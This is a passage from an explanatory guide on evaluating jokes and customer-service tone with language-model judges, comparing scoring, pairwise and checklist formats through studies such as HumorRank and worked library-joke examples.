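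The votes are also spread thinly. The trial round's English table lists 25 systems, which can form 300 pairs. With 300 headlines, that would make 90,000 possible battles, so most pairs of jokes would get one vote or none. When a judge disagrees with a single vote, a developer can't tell whether the judge was wrong or the voter had unusual taste unless several people vote on the same pair. The developer could arrange this for pairs of library jokes, then measure the judge's agreement with people separately for unanimous and split pairs.

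## Choosing between scores and comparisons

In JEST, writers scored each text, while in MWAHAHA, voters chose between two jokes. A developer can ask a judge to do either. Scores cost less than comparisons and can be given to a joke on its own, but judges often give many jokes the same score. Comparisons push the judge to choose between similar jokes, but the results can contradict one another.

### What the judge reads and returns

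To give an absolute score, the judge reads the headline and one response and returns a number, as in the library prompt. To make a pairwise comparison, it reads the headline and two responses and returns the letter of the funnier one, or "tie" if the prompt allows it. For a listwise ranking, it reads every response at once and returns them in order.

Scoring *n* jokes takes *n* calls to the judge, while comparing every pair takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Many judges also favour a text because of its position in the prompt, so developers often run each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of calls.

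| Format | Calls for 12 jokes | Calls for 100 jokes |
|---|---|---|
| One list | 1 | 1 |
| Absolute scores | 12 | 100 |
| Every pair, one order | 66 | 4,950 |
| Every pair, both orders | 132 | 9,900 |

Asking the judge to rank all the answers in a single list takes the least compute, and it can work well if the list is short. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had GPT-4o rank six chatbot answers to each MT-Bench question. Its ranking matched people's preferences on 86.8% of pairs. Agreement fell to 83.7% when the prompt told the model to compare every pair before writing the list. However, ranking without these comparisons was the format most sensitive to the order of the answers in the prompt.

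*Who can we trust?* (2026) gives the usual view that comparisons tend to be more stable than scores and closer to human judgment. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that this depends on the judge. On RewardBench, a collection of paired answers in which one is known to be better, GPT-4o was right on 90.5% of pairs when it compared the answers and 88.0% when it scored them separately. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, was right on 74.2% when comparing and 79.3% when scoring. The researchers think that a judge has to be fairly capable to benefit from seeing both answers. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, so these results may not carry over to jokes.

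### Averaging over the judge's probabilities

Before a judge prints a score, the model computes a probability for each number it could print. Normally it prints the most probable one, and the developer never sees the rest. A probability-weighted score uses all of them:

score = Σ *k* × *p*(*k*),

where *p*(*k*) is the probability of the number *k*, and the sum runs over the whole scale.

Suppose the judge scores the library pun and the Bolivia joke from 1 to 5. For the pun, it gives probabilities of 40% to a 3, 50% to a 4 and 10% to a 5. For the joke, the probabilities are 10%, 50% and 40%. The judge prints a 4 for both, but the average weighted by these probabilities is 3.7 for the pun and 4.3 for the joke. Averaging can therefore separate outputs with the same printed score, as long as the probabilities behind those scores differ.

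Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the average with the most probable score or verdict in 120 combinations of judge, format and test, and the average was more accurate in 92. When judges scored answers separately, the average helped mostly by breaking ties. On a scale from 1 to 9, GPT-4o's printed scores tied on 17% of the RewardBench pairs, and the average picked the better answer in 72% of those. On the other pairs, the two methods were about equally accurate.

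A finer scale does not remove the need for averaging. When the researchers extended the scale to 99 points, the share of ties in GPT-4o's printed scores rose slightly, to 20%. The model assigns more probability to round numbers. In one setting, multiples of five had an average probability of 3.6% each, compared with 0.2% for the numbers next to them.

The library prompt asks the judge for its reasons before the score, which may make averaging less useful. Once the judge has written that a joke is clever, a high score is almost certain, so the probabilities cluster around one number. When GPT-4o gave its explanation first, the standard deviation of its probabilities on MT-Bench fell from 0.116 to 0.041 of the scale. On RewardBench, explaining first lowered the accuracy of averaged scores from 79.3% to 72.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, and by less than one percentage point for GPT-4o. A developer who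 wants both an average and an explanation can ask for the score first.

Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also found that averaging usually works better than using the printed score. The best score range varied between judges and datasets, so a developer has to test a few. Some providers do not reveal the probabilities used for averaging, and averaging adds little if a judge is almost certain of the same number for every joke.

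Even with averaging, a judge's scores and comparisons can disagree. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) had four judges both score and compare the same answers, and the results conflicted on 23% to 37% of pairs. These include pairs where the judge gave both answers the same score but preferred one in the comparison, so some of the conflict comes from using a five-point scale. Averaging scores on a 100-point scale reduced the conflict to between 15% and 29% of pairs.

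### Four formats tested on jokes

To rank language models by how funny their jokes are, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) tried several judging formats in *HumorRank* before settling on one. For the scoring tests, they collected roughly 11 to 15 jokes for each of at least 1,000 headlines.

| Format | Judgments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0–100, with a description of each band | 17,317 | Scores clustered in a high band |
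| Four dimensions from 1 to 5, combined into a total out of 100 | About 12,000 | 88.5% of totals were exactly 70 |
| 1–20 | About 12,000 | 82.7% of scores were between 13 and 16 |
| Early comparison prompt | Pilot | About 62% ties |

Llama 3.3 70B scored the jokes from 0 to 100, and scores for jokes about the same headline had an average spread of 20.6 points. For example, fifteen jokes about body wipes received only six different scores, from 62 to 87. Ajayi and Mitra think the judge overrated long, rambling jokes in this set and underrated tight ones. The example doesn't clearly show this, because the shortest joke tied for the top score and the two lowest-rated jokes were 90 and 113 words long.

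They then split funniness into incongruity, resolution, language and punchline, expecting separate scores to force the judge to distinguish between jokes. But the judge gave most jokes nearly the same set of scores, such as 4, 4, 3 and 4. On 30.8% of headlines, every joke received the same total. For the 1–20 scale, they told the judge to act as a seasoned comedy judge, but on 22.2% of headlines the scores still differed by no more than one point.

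Ajayi and Mitra conclude that absolute scores can't produce a ranking of models in this setting, however good the rubric. The totals of exactly 70 are strong evidence against the four-dimension format, since nobody can rank jokes that all have the same score. The evidence against the other two formats is weaker. Jokes of similar quality ought to get similar scores, and the tests did not check whether people preferred the higher-scoring jokes. Small differences can also add up over 1,000 headlines, so bunched scores might still rank the models correctly. None of the tests used probability-weighted scores, which might have broken some of the ties.

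The results may also be specific to the judge, which dates from 2024. In JEST, newer models gave absolute scores that matched the joke writers' ratings well, although the plain texts in that set made the task easier.

The comparison format also failed at first. The early prompt encouraged long reasoning, and the judge usually rated the jokes equal. Ajayi and Mitra changed the instructions to trust a first impression and to declare a tie only when the jokes were genuinely equal, which reduced the number of ties. The wording of a prompt can therefore matter as much as the choice of format.

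*lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* also argues that comparisons provide a stronger signal than absolute scores. Its models, which learned from people's votes on pairs of jokes, predicted human choices better than a language model that was asked which joke was better. But the language model was also comparing pairs, so the result mainly supports learning from human votes.

### From verdicts to ratings

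In HumorRank's final method, nine models each write a joke for every prompt. The prompts are 300 headlines from MWAHAHA and 400 items from a second collection, Humor Transfer Bench, which adds everyday situations, quotations and other material. The judge sees the prompt and two jokes, then returns a short explanation and a verdict of A, B or tie. It also picks labels from fixed lists for what worked in the winning joke, such as wordplay or absurdity, and what went wrong in the losing one, such as a cliché or a buried punchline. Ajayi and Mitra based the lists on the General Theory of Verbal Humor, which analyses a joke by features such as the clash between two ways of reading a situation.

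Nine models form 36 pairs, so the headlines require 10,800 comparisons and the second collection requires 14,400. Each judge gives one verdict on each pair of jokes. Ajayi and Mitra swapped the order of the jokes across comparisons so that no model would benefit from always coming first. This helps make the totals fair, but position can still decide the verdict on a particular pair.

As in MWAHAHA, a Bradley–Terry model then converts the verdicts into ratings. If models *i* and *j* have ratings *R*ᵢ and *R*ⱼ, the probability that *i* wins is

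P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ⱼ − *R*ᵢ)/400)).

A computer searches for the ratings that make the recorded verdicts most probable. Only differences between ratings matter, so Ajayi and Mitra anchored the scale at 1000. On the headlines, GPT-5 came first with 1307.5 and Kimi K2 second with 1156.9. The difference is 150.6, and 10^(−150.6/400) is about 0.42, so the judge should prefer GPT-5's joke to Kimi K2's for about 1/(1 + 0.42), or 70%, of headlines.

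The full tournament took about 48 hours on a high-end graphics processor for one judge. When less computing time is available, Ajayi and Mitra use Swiss pairing, a system used in chess tournaments. After each round, the program pairs models with similar provisional standings, giving priority to pairs that have met least often. This uses the available time for close contests instead of matches with an obvious winner.

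Swiss pairing makes raw win rates misleading because the models face different opponents. In a Swiss tournament with 12 comparisons per headline, HumorGen-7B, a small model trained to write jokes, won 64.1% of its matches and Gemini 2.5 Pro won 52.8%. Gemini still had the higher rating, 1126 to 1042, because Bradley–Terry ratings account for the strength of the opponents.

The ranking stayed close to that of the full tournament with a third of the comparisons. With 8 comparisons per headline, first place and the last two places did not change, but Kimi K2 fell from second to fourth.

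HumorGen-7B came fourth on the headlines and third on the other collection, ahead of much larger models. But Ajayi and Mitra, who introduced the model in *HumorGen* (2026), used the same Llama judge to rank the jokes for its training data, so it may have learned to write jokes that this judge ranks highly. The second judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, wasn't used to rank that data and placed the model third and fourth, so training on the Llama judge's rankings can't easily explain the whole result.

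### Agreement on models and on single jokes

Ajayi and Mitra picked Llama and Qwen as judges after rejecting GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which usually preferred their own jokes. The two judges gave the same verdict on 82.9% of the 25,200 comparisons, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.658. Their rankings of the nine models put 34 of the 36 pairs of models in the same order and 2 in opposite orders. Kendall's tau, the difference between those two shares, was 0.889.

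To compare the judges with people, Ajayi and Mitra recruited three master's students with some background in humour and language technology. The students saw 90 pairs of jokes without the models' names and chose the funnier joke or a tie. As in MWAHAHA, every pair contained two real attempts at a joke. Alpha for the three students was 0.416. Adding the Llama judge as a fourth rater raised it to 0.432, while adding the Qwen judge instead lowered it to 0.407. Ajayi and Mitra conclude that the judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other.

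The level of agreement is hard to interpret. Ajayi and Mitra describe recording each vote as the name of the winning model. Only two of the nine models can win a given pair, but alpha estimates chance agreement by shuffling the votes among all pairs. If the models appeared equally often, two shuffled votes would match one time in nine, giving an expected disagreement of 0.889. Two readers tossing coins would disagree on half the pairs, so their alpha would be 1 − 0.5/0.889, or 0.44. If the votes were coded this way, the students agreed no more than they would have by tossing coins.

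If the votes recorded only whether joke A or joke B won, an alpha of 0.416 would mean that two students agreed on about 71% of pairs. The judges' alpha of 0.658 fits this coding, since 1 − 0.171/0.5 = 0.658. The students' percentage agreement would show whether the votes were coded this way.

Two judges can often disagree about single jokes and still rank the models the same way. Suppose that each judge independently prefers model A's joke to model B's on 60% of headlines. Both prefer A on 36% of headlines (0.6 × 0.6) and both prefer B on 16% (0.4 × 0.4), so they agree on only 52%. But over 300 headlines, each judge should prefer A about 180 times, and the chance that A fails to win a majority is less than one in a thousand, so both judges will almost certainly rank A above B.

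Averaging reduces random disagreement between the two judges but does not remove a bias they share, such as a preference for longer jokes. It also does not help a developer pick the best of twelve jokes about one headline when each verdict compares only two of them.

Consistent verdicts don't guarantee agreement with readers either. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) tested a judge on pairs of creative texts. The judge kept its preference on quality 83.3% of the time when the researchers reversed the order of the texts. But it matched the human preference on only 40% of the 30 pairs that people had also compared, with a weighted kappa of 0.078. This estimate of agreement is rough because it rests on 30 pairs with one reader each.

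### Preferences that form a circle

A judge may prefer joke A to joke B, B to C, and C to A, and no ranking can match all three verdicts. *TAME* (2026) gives a small example of how even a careful judge can produce such a cycle. The judge rates three jokes on surprise, clarity and freshness, and in each comparison prefers the joke that is better on at least two of these.

| | Surprise | Clarity | Freshness |
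|---|---|---|---|
| Joke A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Joke B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Joke C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Joke B beats joke A on clarity and freshness, C beats B on surprise and freshness, and A beats C on surprise and clarity. All three jokes average 0.6, so a judge that compared averages would rate them equally. A Bradley–Terry model would also give them equal ratings, which hides the judge's clear preference in every pair.

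Differences in taste can have the same effect. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a model's verdicts may mix several orderings, each internally consistent. If a judge sometimes answers like a reader who loves puns and sometimes like one who hates them, its combined verdicts can form a cycle. For humour, some cycles may reflect real differences between audiences. Naming the audience in the prompt might reduce these cycles.

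Developers can count cycles without any human ratings. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a measure from classical statistics. If a judge compares every pair of *n* texts without ties, and text *i* wins *s*ᵢ comparisons, the number of three-way cycles is

T = C(*n*, 3) − Σ C(*s*ᵢ, 2),

where C(*n*, 3) is the number of ways to choose three texts from *n*. The coefficient of consistency is ζ = 1 − T/Tₘₐₓ, where Tₘₐₓ is the largest possible number of cycles. Suppose that five library jokes win 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons. There are 10 groups of three, and the sum is 6 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 8, so two of the groups are cycles. Five texts can form at most five cycles, so ζ is 0.6.

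A high ζ doesn't make a ranking reliable. A judge that put the jokes in a new random order on each run and answered every comparison according to that order would have a ζ of 1, but its ranking would change from run to run. Pokharel and colleagues therefore also recommend repeating the whole procedure and comparing the rankings. When they tested three models on deciding who should get housing or emergency care first, a Llama model had the fewest cycles, but a Qwen model gave the most similar rankings across runs.

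Ajayi and Mitra report no cycles (a transitivity score of 1.0) for either judge on either collection. Studies of other tasks do find cycles. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, the rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared three chatbots' answers to the same instruction. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, between 4% and 8% of these triples were inconsistent, and the rate was highest when the three chatbots were about equally good. With GPT-3.5-Turbo the rate was 21% to 23%, close to the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each pair.

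The results are compatible because HumorRank's score counts cycles among models, not among jokes. The result between any two models is a majority over hundreds of prompts, so a few inconsistent triples of jokes hardly affect it. Xu and colleagues likewise found cycles on single instructions, but none among 20 chatbots when they averaged over all the instructions and ran each comparison in both orders. A score of 1.0 therefore supports a leaderboard of models, but it doesn't show that the judge can put nine jokes about one headline in a consistent order. Ajayi and Mitra have every pairwise verdict for every headline, so they could count the cycles among jokes directly.

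Ties add another kind of contradiction, in which a judge calls A equal to B and B equal to C but prefers A to C. *TrustJudge* counted these together with cycles and found at least one in 15% to 55% of groups of five answers, depending on the judge. Most of them involved ties. It reduced this to between 4% and 18% by running both orders, adding up the probabilities of each verdict and choosing the verdict with the largest total. Xu and colleagues also found that allowing ties increased inconsistency, which supports HumorRank's instruction to use them sparingly. But without ties, a judge with no real preference has to pick a winner.

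Inconsistent preferences also make it unreliable to compare every model with one fixed baseline, a popular way to save money. Xu and colleagues tried each of 20 chatbots as the baseline, and only 20% of the chatbots kept the same rank whichever baseline was used. Comparing every pair of models and calculating Bradley–Terry ratings avoids this problem. It also matched rankings from human votes slightly better, with a rank correlation of 0.964 against 0.950 after both methods were corrected for answer length. To reduce the number of comparisons, Xu and colleagues propose a version of Swiss pairing that needs 5 opponents instead of 19 to place a new model in a table of 20.

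### When to use each format

Comparisons can make a judge more sensitive to irrelevant features. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) added irrelevant features that judges tend to favour to the weaker texts. This reversed about 35% of pairwise verdicts but only 9% of those based on absolute scores. A plausible reason is that when two jokes are about equally funny, a small difference in style is enough to decide a comparison but may not change a score by a whole point.

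The advantage of comparisons may also be smaller than it looks. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that comparisons did better than absolute scores at judging research papers because of where the scores fell on the scale, mostly on 6 and 7, not because comparisons ordered the papers better. The advantage disappeared after recalibration. If a judge's joke scores are too high but in the right order, a developer can accept the top quarter of jokes instead of every joke above 8. This doesn't help when most of the scores are identical, as in HumorRank's four-dimension test.

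A comparison can show which of two jokes is funnier, but not whether either is funny. If a model writes twelve dull remarks about the library, a tournament will still produce a winner. One solution is to include a few jokes that people have already rated. If library users gave the Bolivia joke an average of 2.5 out of 3, a new joke that regularly beats it is probably worth showing to them.

The developer can also combine the formats. The judge first gives each of the twelve jokes about the library a probability-weighted score, and the developer discards any below a threshold set with human ratings. The judge then compares each pair of the best four in both orders. This takes 12 calls for the scores and 12 for the comparisons, instead of 132 for a full tournament. If no joke reaches the threshold, the developer can ask for new ones without running any comparisons.

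## Breaking humour or tone into sub-questions

A score or a comparison gives one verdict on a whole joke. If a judge gives the library pun a 3 and the Bolivia joke a 4, the developer can't tell whether the judge identified why the man is in Bolivia. Developers therefore often replace "Is this funny?" with sub-questions, such as whether the punchline comes last or whether a reader can find the second meaning. They hope a judge will answer these more consistently. A person can also check each answer against the text.

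Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish three levels of detail in written criteria. Holistic criteria produce one overall judgment, analytic criteria produce a separate score for each dimension, and atomic criteria, such as a checklist, produce yes-or-no answers. HumorRank's failed test with four dimensions used analytic criteria, and it may have failed because "punchline" and "resolution" are almost as hard to rate as funniness itself.

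### Observable features and restated verdicts

A good test of a sub-question is whether two people who disagree about a joke could settle the answer by pointing to the text. For example, someone who dislikes the Bolivia joke can still agree that the revealing words, "starts packing", come at the end. By contrast, "Is the punchline surprising?" mostly restates "Is this funny?", because people's answers will usually depend on whether they laughed.

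| Restates the quality | Asks about something observable |
|---|---|
| Is the punchline surprising? | Does the ending change what the beginning seemed to mean? |
| Is the wordplay clever? | Does one word have two meanings that both fit the sentence? |
| Is the joke original? | Is the idea missing from ten quick attempts at the same headline? |
| Is the reply compassionate? | Does the reply mention the customer's loss before the account? |

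In *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra report the labels their judge gave to winning and losing jokes in 41,976 comparisons. The judge labelled 69.0% of losing jokes "weak punchline", which adds little to the verdict that they lost. It labelled 12.9% "buried punchline", a fault that a writer could find and fix. Among winners, 96.1% got a label for the position of the punchline, but this reveals little about why they won because the judge doesn't use that label for losers. The judge also returns its verdict and labels together, so the labels may only justify a choice it has already made.

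*Puns Lost in Translation* (Ermakova, Kuzmin and Kamps, 2026) uses two observable questions to judge French translations of English puns. It counts a translation as successful if it keeps the meaning and contains wordplay. Two translation students answered both questions for 598 translations. Their agreement, measured with Gwet's AC1, was 0.838 on meaning and 0.898 on wordplay. AC1 corrects for chance agreement and suits data where one answer is much more common. Most of the translations were literal and had no wordplay, so many of the answers were probably easy.

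The researchers then marked the words that carry the double meaning in human translations. For "Old photographers never die, they just lose their focus", these include "objectif", which means both a lens and a goal. A program can check whether a new translation contains any of the marked words, so part of an open-ended quality can be tested with a simple rule. However, the program will miss a good pun that no translator thought of, and it will accept "objectif" in a sentence where only one meaning fits.

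### Questions from a theory of humour

Sub-questions can come from a theory of what jokes are made of. The General Theory of Verbal Humor has dominated humour theory for a quarter of a century, according to *Oppositions, overlaps, and ontologies* (2019), a paper critical of it. The theory grew out of earlier work by the linguist Victor Raskin, as Krikmann (2006) describes in *Contemporary Linguistic Theories of Humour*. In 1985 Raskin proposed that a text carries a joke if it fits, at least in part, two opposed scripts. A script is roughly what a reader knows about a type of situation.

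In Raskin's favourite example, a patient with a bronchial whisper asks whether the doctor is at home. The doctor's young wife whispers that he isn't and tells the patient to come right in. Whispering fits both a visit to a doctor and a visit to a lover, and the invitation makes the reader switch from the first script to the second.

Raskin and Salvatore Attardo later added five components to the opposition of scripts. The table lists all six from most abstract to most concrete, with an application to the Bolivia joke and a suggested sub-question for each.

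| Component | What it covers | In the Bolivia joke | Possible sub-question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script opposition | The two clashing situations | Returning a library book; living as a fugitive | Does the response combine two situations that rarely go together? |
| Logical mechanism | The playful reasoning that links them | An unpaid late fee is a reason to flee the country | Can a reader say how one situation leads to the other? |
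| Situation | The other people, objects and actions | A false name, a library book, packing | Does every detail belong to one of the two situations? |
| Target | The person or group the joke is about | The man with the overdue book | Would the intended readers accept a joke about this target? |
| Narrative strategy | The form, such as a riddle or dialogue | A scene in one sentence | Does the response keep to one form? |
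| Language | The wording and the place of the punchline | "Starts packing" comes last | Do the revealing words come at the end? |

Developers have put the theory into judges' prompts in different ways. *HUMORCHAIN* (2025) has a judge use the six components to decide whether an image's title is humorous. The question for script opposition is "Does the title create a contrast, surprise, or double meaning with the image?" This combines three questions, so a yes doesn't show which one the judge was answering. Ajayi and Mitra map their labels for incongruity to script opposition, wordplay and absurdity to the logical mechanism, commitment to a framing to narrative strategy, and timing and conciseness to language. They map no labels to target or situation.

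The theory is an imperfect source of questions. Krikmann describes an experiment in which the psychologist Willibald Ruch had 534 people rate how similar pairs of jokes were. If the theory's hierarchy was right, jokes that differed in a more abstract component should have seemed less alike. This held for language, narrative strategy and target, but not for the other three components. The logical mechanism did not fall where the hierarchy predicted, and Ruch's team suggested, as one possible explanation, that it might not be a real component. A judge may therefore struggle to answer questions about it consistently.

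More basically, the theory describes how jokes are built and doesn't measure how good they are. The library pun also has two scripts (paying a penalty and being content), a mechanism that links them and a recognisable form. *Oppositions, overlaps, and ontologies* argues that opposed and overlapping scripts aren't even enough to identify a joke. A sober news report about a firefighter arrested for arson also combines two opposed situations. Questions drawn from the theory can help a judge notice how a joke works, but the developer needs other questions to tell good jokes from weak ones.

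### Questions from experts, instructions, readers and the web

Expert criteria often start as broad words, such as "fluency" or "economy", that someone has to turn into questions. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) does this in stages for summaries and chatbot replies. People first divide each dimension into parts and write a yes-or-no question for each part. GPT-4o then adds questions that approach the same part from another angle or go into more detail. For example, a question about whether all words are spelled correctly leads to one about the spelling of names. Finally, the model removes questions that repeat others, stray from the dimension or would get a yes for worse writing. Lee and colleagues had people divide the dimensions because language models tended to mix up dimensions such as coherence and fluency.

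A comedy writer might suggest "economy" as a criterion for jokes. The judge's developer could turn this into the question "Would the joke still work if a word were removed?", where "no" counts in the joke's favour. A more specific question would be "Does the response stop without explaining the joke?"

**The instruction** is the easiest source to use. Zhou and Tan (2026) describe a 2024 method called TICK in their paper on *AutoChecklist*, a software library that combines ten published ways of making and scoring checklists. TICK gives a language model the user's instruction and has it write the checklist in one step. For the library task, a model would probably write "Is the response one sentence?" and "Does it include the word 'library'?", which code can check. From the word "joke" it might write "Is the response funny?", which is the question the developer was trying to replace. The instruction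 contains little information for writing questions between these two extremes.

**Readers' comments** can fill that gap. Library users might write "took me a second" about the Bolivia joke and "heard it before" about the pun. One method in Zhou and Tan's collection turns such comments into general questions and merges those that overlap. These two might become "Does the reader have to infer something?" and "Is the idea missing from other attempts?" Another method has people and language models think aloud while they evaluate texts, groups their remarks, and writes questions from each group. If people have chosen between pairs of jokes without commenting, a language model can compare the chosen and rejected jokes and propose questions that separate them.

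**Advice on the web** is useful when the developer doesn't know what experts look for. *EVALAGENT* (Wadhwa, Sprague and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches for it. A language model turns the writing task into searches, such as "How to write an engaging fight scene?" The system scores the resulting pages for expertise and relevance, keeps the top five for each search, and uses each page to answer the search question. It then combines the answers into criteria, rewrites them to suit the original task and ranks them by relevance. For the fight scene, advice about short sentences and changes of speed became a criterion about varying the pace to reflect the characters' emotions.

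Human raters found these criteria less obvious than those taken directly from the instruction (0.58 against 0.96 on average), but also somewhat less useful (2.46 against 2.94 out of 3). Wadhwa and colleagues therefore also built a version that combines the web criteria with others written by a language model. For jokes, a search might well turn up advice to put the funny word last. Whether a joke does this is a sensible question to ask, but a developer can't learn from general advice that "fine" is an overused pun in jokes about library fees.

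### Questions from a judge's own mistakes

A developer who already has human preferences can look at where the judge gets them wrong. Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef (2026), in *SESSE*, automate this for pairs of chatbot answers:

1. The judge compares 1,985 pairs from RewardBench without any sub-questions, and the program keeps the pairs where its verdict differs from the correct label.
2. For these errors, the judge writes questions with a condition, in the form "If [condition], which response better [has some property]: A, B or NA?" NA means that the question does not apply.
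3. The program sorts the questions into 25 groups by meaning. It orders the questions in each group so that each new one differs as much as possible from those before it, and keeps up to ten.
4. A language model writes a general condition for each group and merges groups that are nearly the same.
5. For a new pair, the judge picks the groups that are relevant and answers their questions. The response with more votes wins.

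Suppose the judge prefers the library pun to the Bolivia joke, but library users prefer the Bolivia joke. The method might produce the question "If both responses are jokes about a news headline, which one leaves more for the reader to work out?"

The method needs no list of criteria in advance, but it depends on accurate human labels. If a label rests on one vote, as it may in MWAHAHA, the program could record a reasonable verdict by the judge as an error and write a question to explain it. A developer could reduce this risk by using only pairs that several readers labelled the same way.

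The questions are also specific to one judge and one kind of text, so a developer who changes either has to repeat the process. With the weakest judge Lee and colleagues tested, a single condition covered 51.9% of the cases, and asking more than three questions per group lowered accuracy because the extra questions were redundant.

### Choices in writing the questions

**Yes-or-no or graded answers.** The difference between yes and no is easier to define than the difference between a 3 and a 4. But some features come in degrees, and *CheckEval* acknowledges that a yes or no fits badly when half of a long text is good and half is poor. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025), which covers the Japanese comedy game Oogiri, uses scales from 0 to 4 with descriptions. For novelty, 0 means that anyone could have thought of the response, and 4 means that it offers a unique perspective.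 *HelloBench* (2024), a test of long texts, compromises by having the judge answer yes-or-no questions on a five-level scale from 0 to 1. For a one-sentence joke, a yes-or-no question is enough to check the position of the punchline, but freshness may need a scale.

The developer can use one general checklist for every headline, which makes results easier to compare. A checklist written for a single headline can include more specific questions, such as whether the response avoids the pun on "fine". The developer can also combine the two approaches by writing six general questions and adding one or two for each headline.

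**Asking questions together or separately.** Asking seven questions about each of twelve jokes takes 84 calls to the judge if each question is asked separately, and 12 if all seven are asked together. In a pilot for CheckEval, Lee and colleagues found no noticeable difference in performance, so they asked several questions together. However, when questions are asked together, a single overall impression of the joke may shape all the answers. A developer can check for this by asking the questions separately on a small sample and comparing the answers. Asking separately takes many calls when the list is long. At ten questions per group, SESSE takes about 282 calls for each pair, although two questions per group were enough for its strongest judge.

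**The judge needs an option for questions that don't apply.** The remark about the library has no punchline, so "Does the punchline come last?" has no correct yes-or-no answer. If the judge has to choose, it will either credit the remark with a well-placed punchline or fault it for a misplaced one.

"Is there a twist?" and "Does the ending change what the beginning meant?" are almost the same question, so a checklist with both counts one feature twice. *AutoChecklist* can find questions with similar meanings and have a language model merge them. Some duplicates will still remain. People who checked CheckEval's questions thought that one or two more per dimension should have been removed.

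**Questions that don't separate responses can be removed or split.** In *Prosa*, Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) wrote 12,920 yes-or-no criteria for 1,000 Brazilian chatbot conversations and tested them on the answers of 16 models. They then removed 34.9% of the criteria: those that every model met or every model failed, those that the two best models failed and the worst one met, and those whose verdict changed when the same judge repeated the evaluation.

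Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) split broad questions into narrower ones in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*. A language model reads the task and eight sample responses, then writes a first set of criteria. If more than two of the responses meet a criterion, the model breaks it into narrower ones. For example, "Does the response contain a joke?" might become "Does it use a double meaning?" and "Does it describe a scene?" The process stops after filters have rejected a set number of proposed criteria, 15 in these experiments. On one test, this process increased the average number of criteria from 7.4 to about 20.

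Shen and colleagues also discard criteria that favour the answers of a small model, Llama3-8B, over those of GPT-4o. This assumes that the stronger model writes better answers, a risky assumption for humour. In HumorRank, a small model trained to write jokes beat much larger ones, so a filter like this might discard the criteria that measure what the small model does well.

Removing every question that all models pass can also be a mistake. Sixteen chatbots may all avoid insulting a grieving customer in a test, but a company would still want to know if a seventeenth insulted one.

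The developer should freeze the list of questions before grading new systems. Otherwise, a new chatbot's higher score may come from easier questions, and the developer may be tempted to add a question that a favourite system happens to pass. Malaquias Junior and colleagues used their first 16 models to choose the criteria, then froze the list so that later models would face the same test.

### A checklist for the library headline

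This checklist draws on the theory, a comedy writer's advice and readers' comments. The intended readers are adults who use a public library. A yes always counts in the response's favour. The answers to question 7 assume that ten quick attempts at the headline would produce the pun on "fine" and plain restatements of the news, but not the fugitive.

| Question | Remark | Pun | Joke |
|---|---|---|---|
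| 1. Does the response add an idea to the news in the headline? | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Does it combine two meanings or situations that rarely go together? | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3. If so, can the intended readers work out the connection without an explanation? | Does not apply | Yes | Yes |
| 4. If so, do the words that reveal the connection come at the very end? | Does not apply | No | Yes |
| 5. Does the reader have to infer an event that the response doesn't state? | No | No | Yes |
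| 6. Does it include a specific person or place that isn't in the headline? | No | No | Yes |
| 7. Is its main idea missing from ten quick attempts at the headline? | No | No | Yes |

The answers put the three responses in the expected order, and they can also help improve the pun. It fails question 4 because "with that" follows "fine", so the writer could try ending on "fine". But the answer to question 7 would still be no, because the pun is worn.

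Small changes in a question's wording can change the answer. If question 4 asked whether the revealing words are among the last five, the pun would pass. The developer should choose the wording before seeing the responses and include an example in the prompt.

Question 6 is easy to answer, but adding "in Bolivia" to the pun, for example, would satisfy it without making the joke any better. The developer could instead ask whether the specific detail helps the reader get the joke. That question is closer to what matters, but people who disagree about the joke will probably disagree about the answer too. Checklist writers often face this trade-off, because a question that anyone can answer by looking at the words may miss what makes them effective.

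The example can't show that the checklist works, because the questions fit three responses whose ranking was already known. The developer would need to test the questions on new jokes that people have rated, especially since *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that checklists do not always improve evaluation.

### A checklist for a reply to a bereaved customer

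Suppose that a woman writes to a phone company to say that her husband has died and that she wants to close his account. Here are two invented replies:

- **Reply A:** "We are sorry to hear that your husband has died. We have closed his account, and you don't need to do anything else."
- **Reply B:** "Sorry for your loss! To close the account, please ask your husband to confirm by text. While you're here, take a look at our summer offers."

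| Question | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reply acknowledge the death before it turns to the account? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it tell the customer what, if anything, to do next? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it avoid asking for anything that only the husband could do? | Yes | No |
| Does it avoid advertising? | Yes | No |
| Does it avoid exclamation marks and emojis? | Yes | No |

Code can answer the last question, and the judge can answer the rest. The questions don't include whether the reply is compassionate, but a reply that failed the third or fourth would hurt most customers in this position. General questions about tone can miss such failures. One question in a *CheckEval* example is whether the tone is consistent throughout, and a reply that was cheerful from beginning to end would pass.

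Checklists probably suit tone better than humour, because a joke can avoid every known mistake and still not make anyone laugh. Good tone in a difficult letter depends heavily on avoiding known mistakes, so a letter that passes every question is likely to be acceptable.

### Grading a model's explanation of a joke

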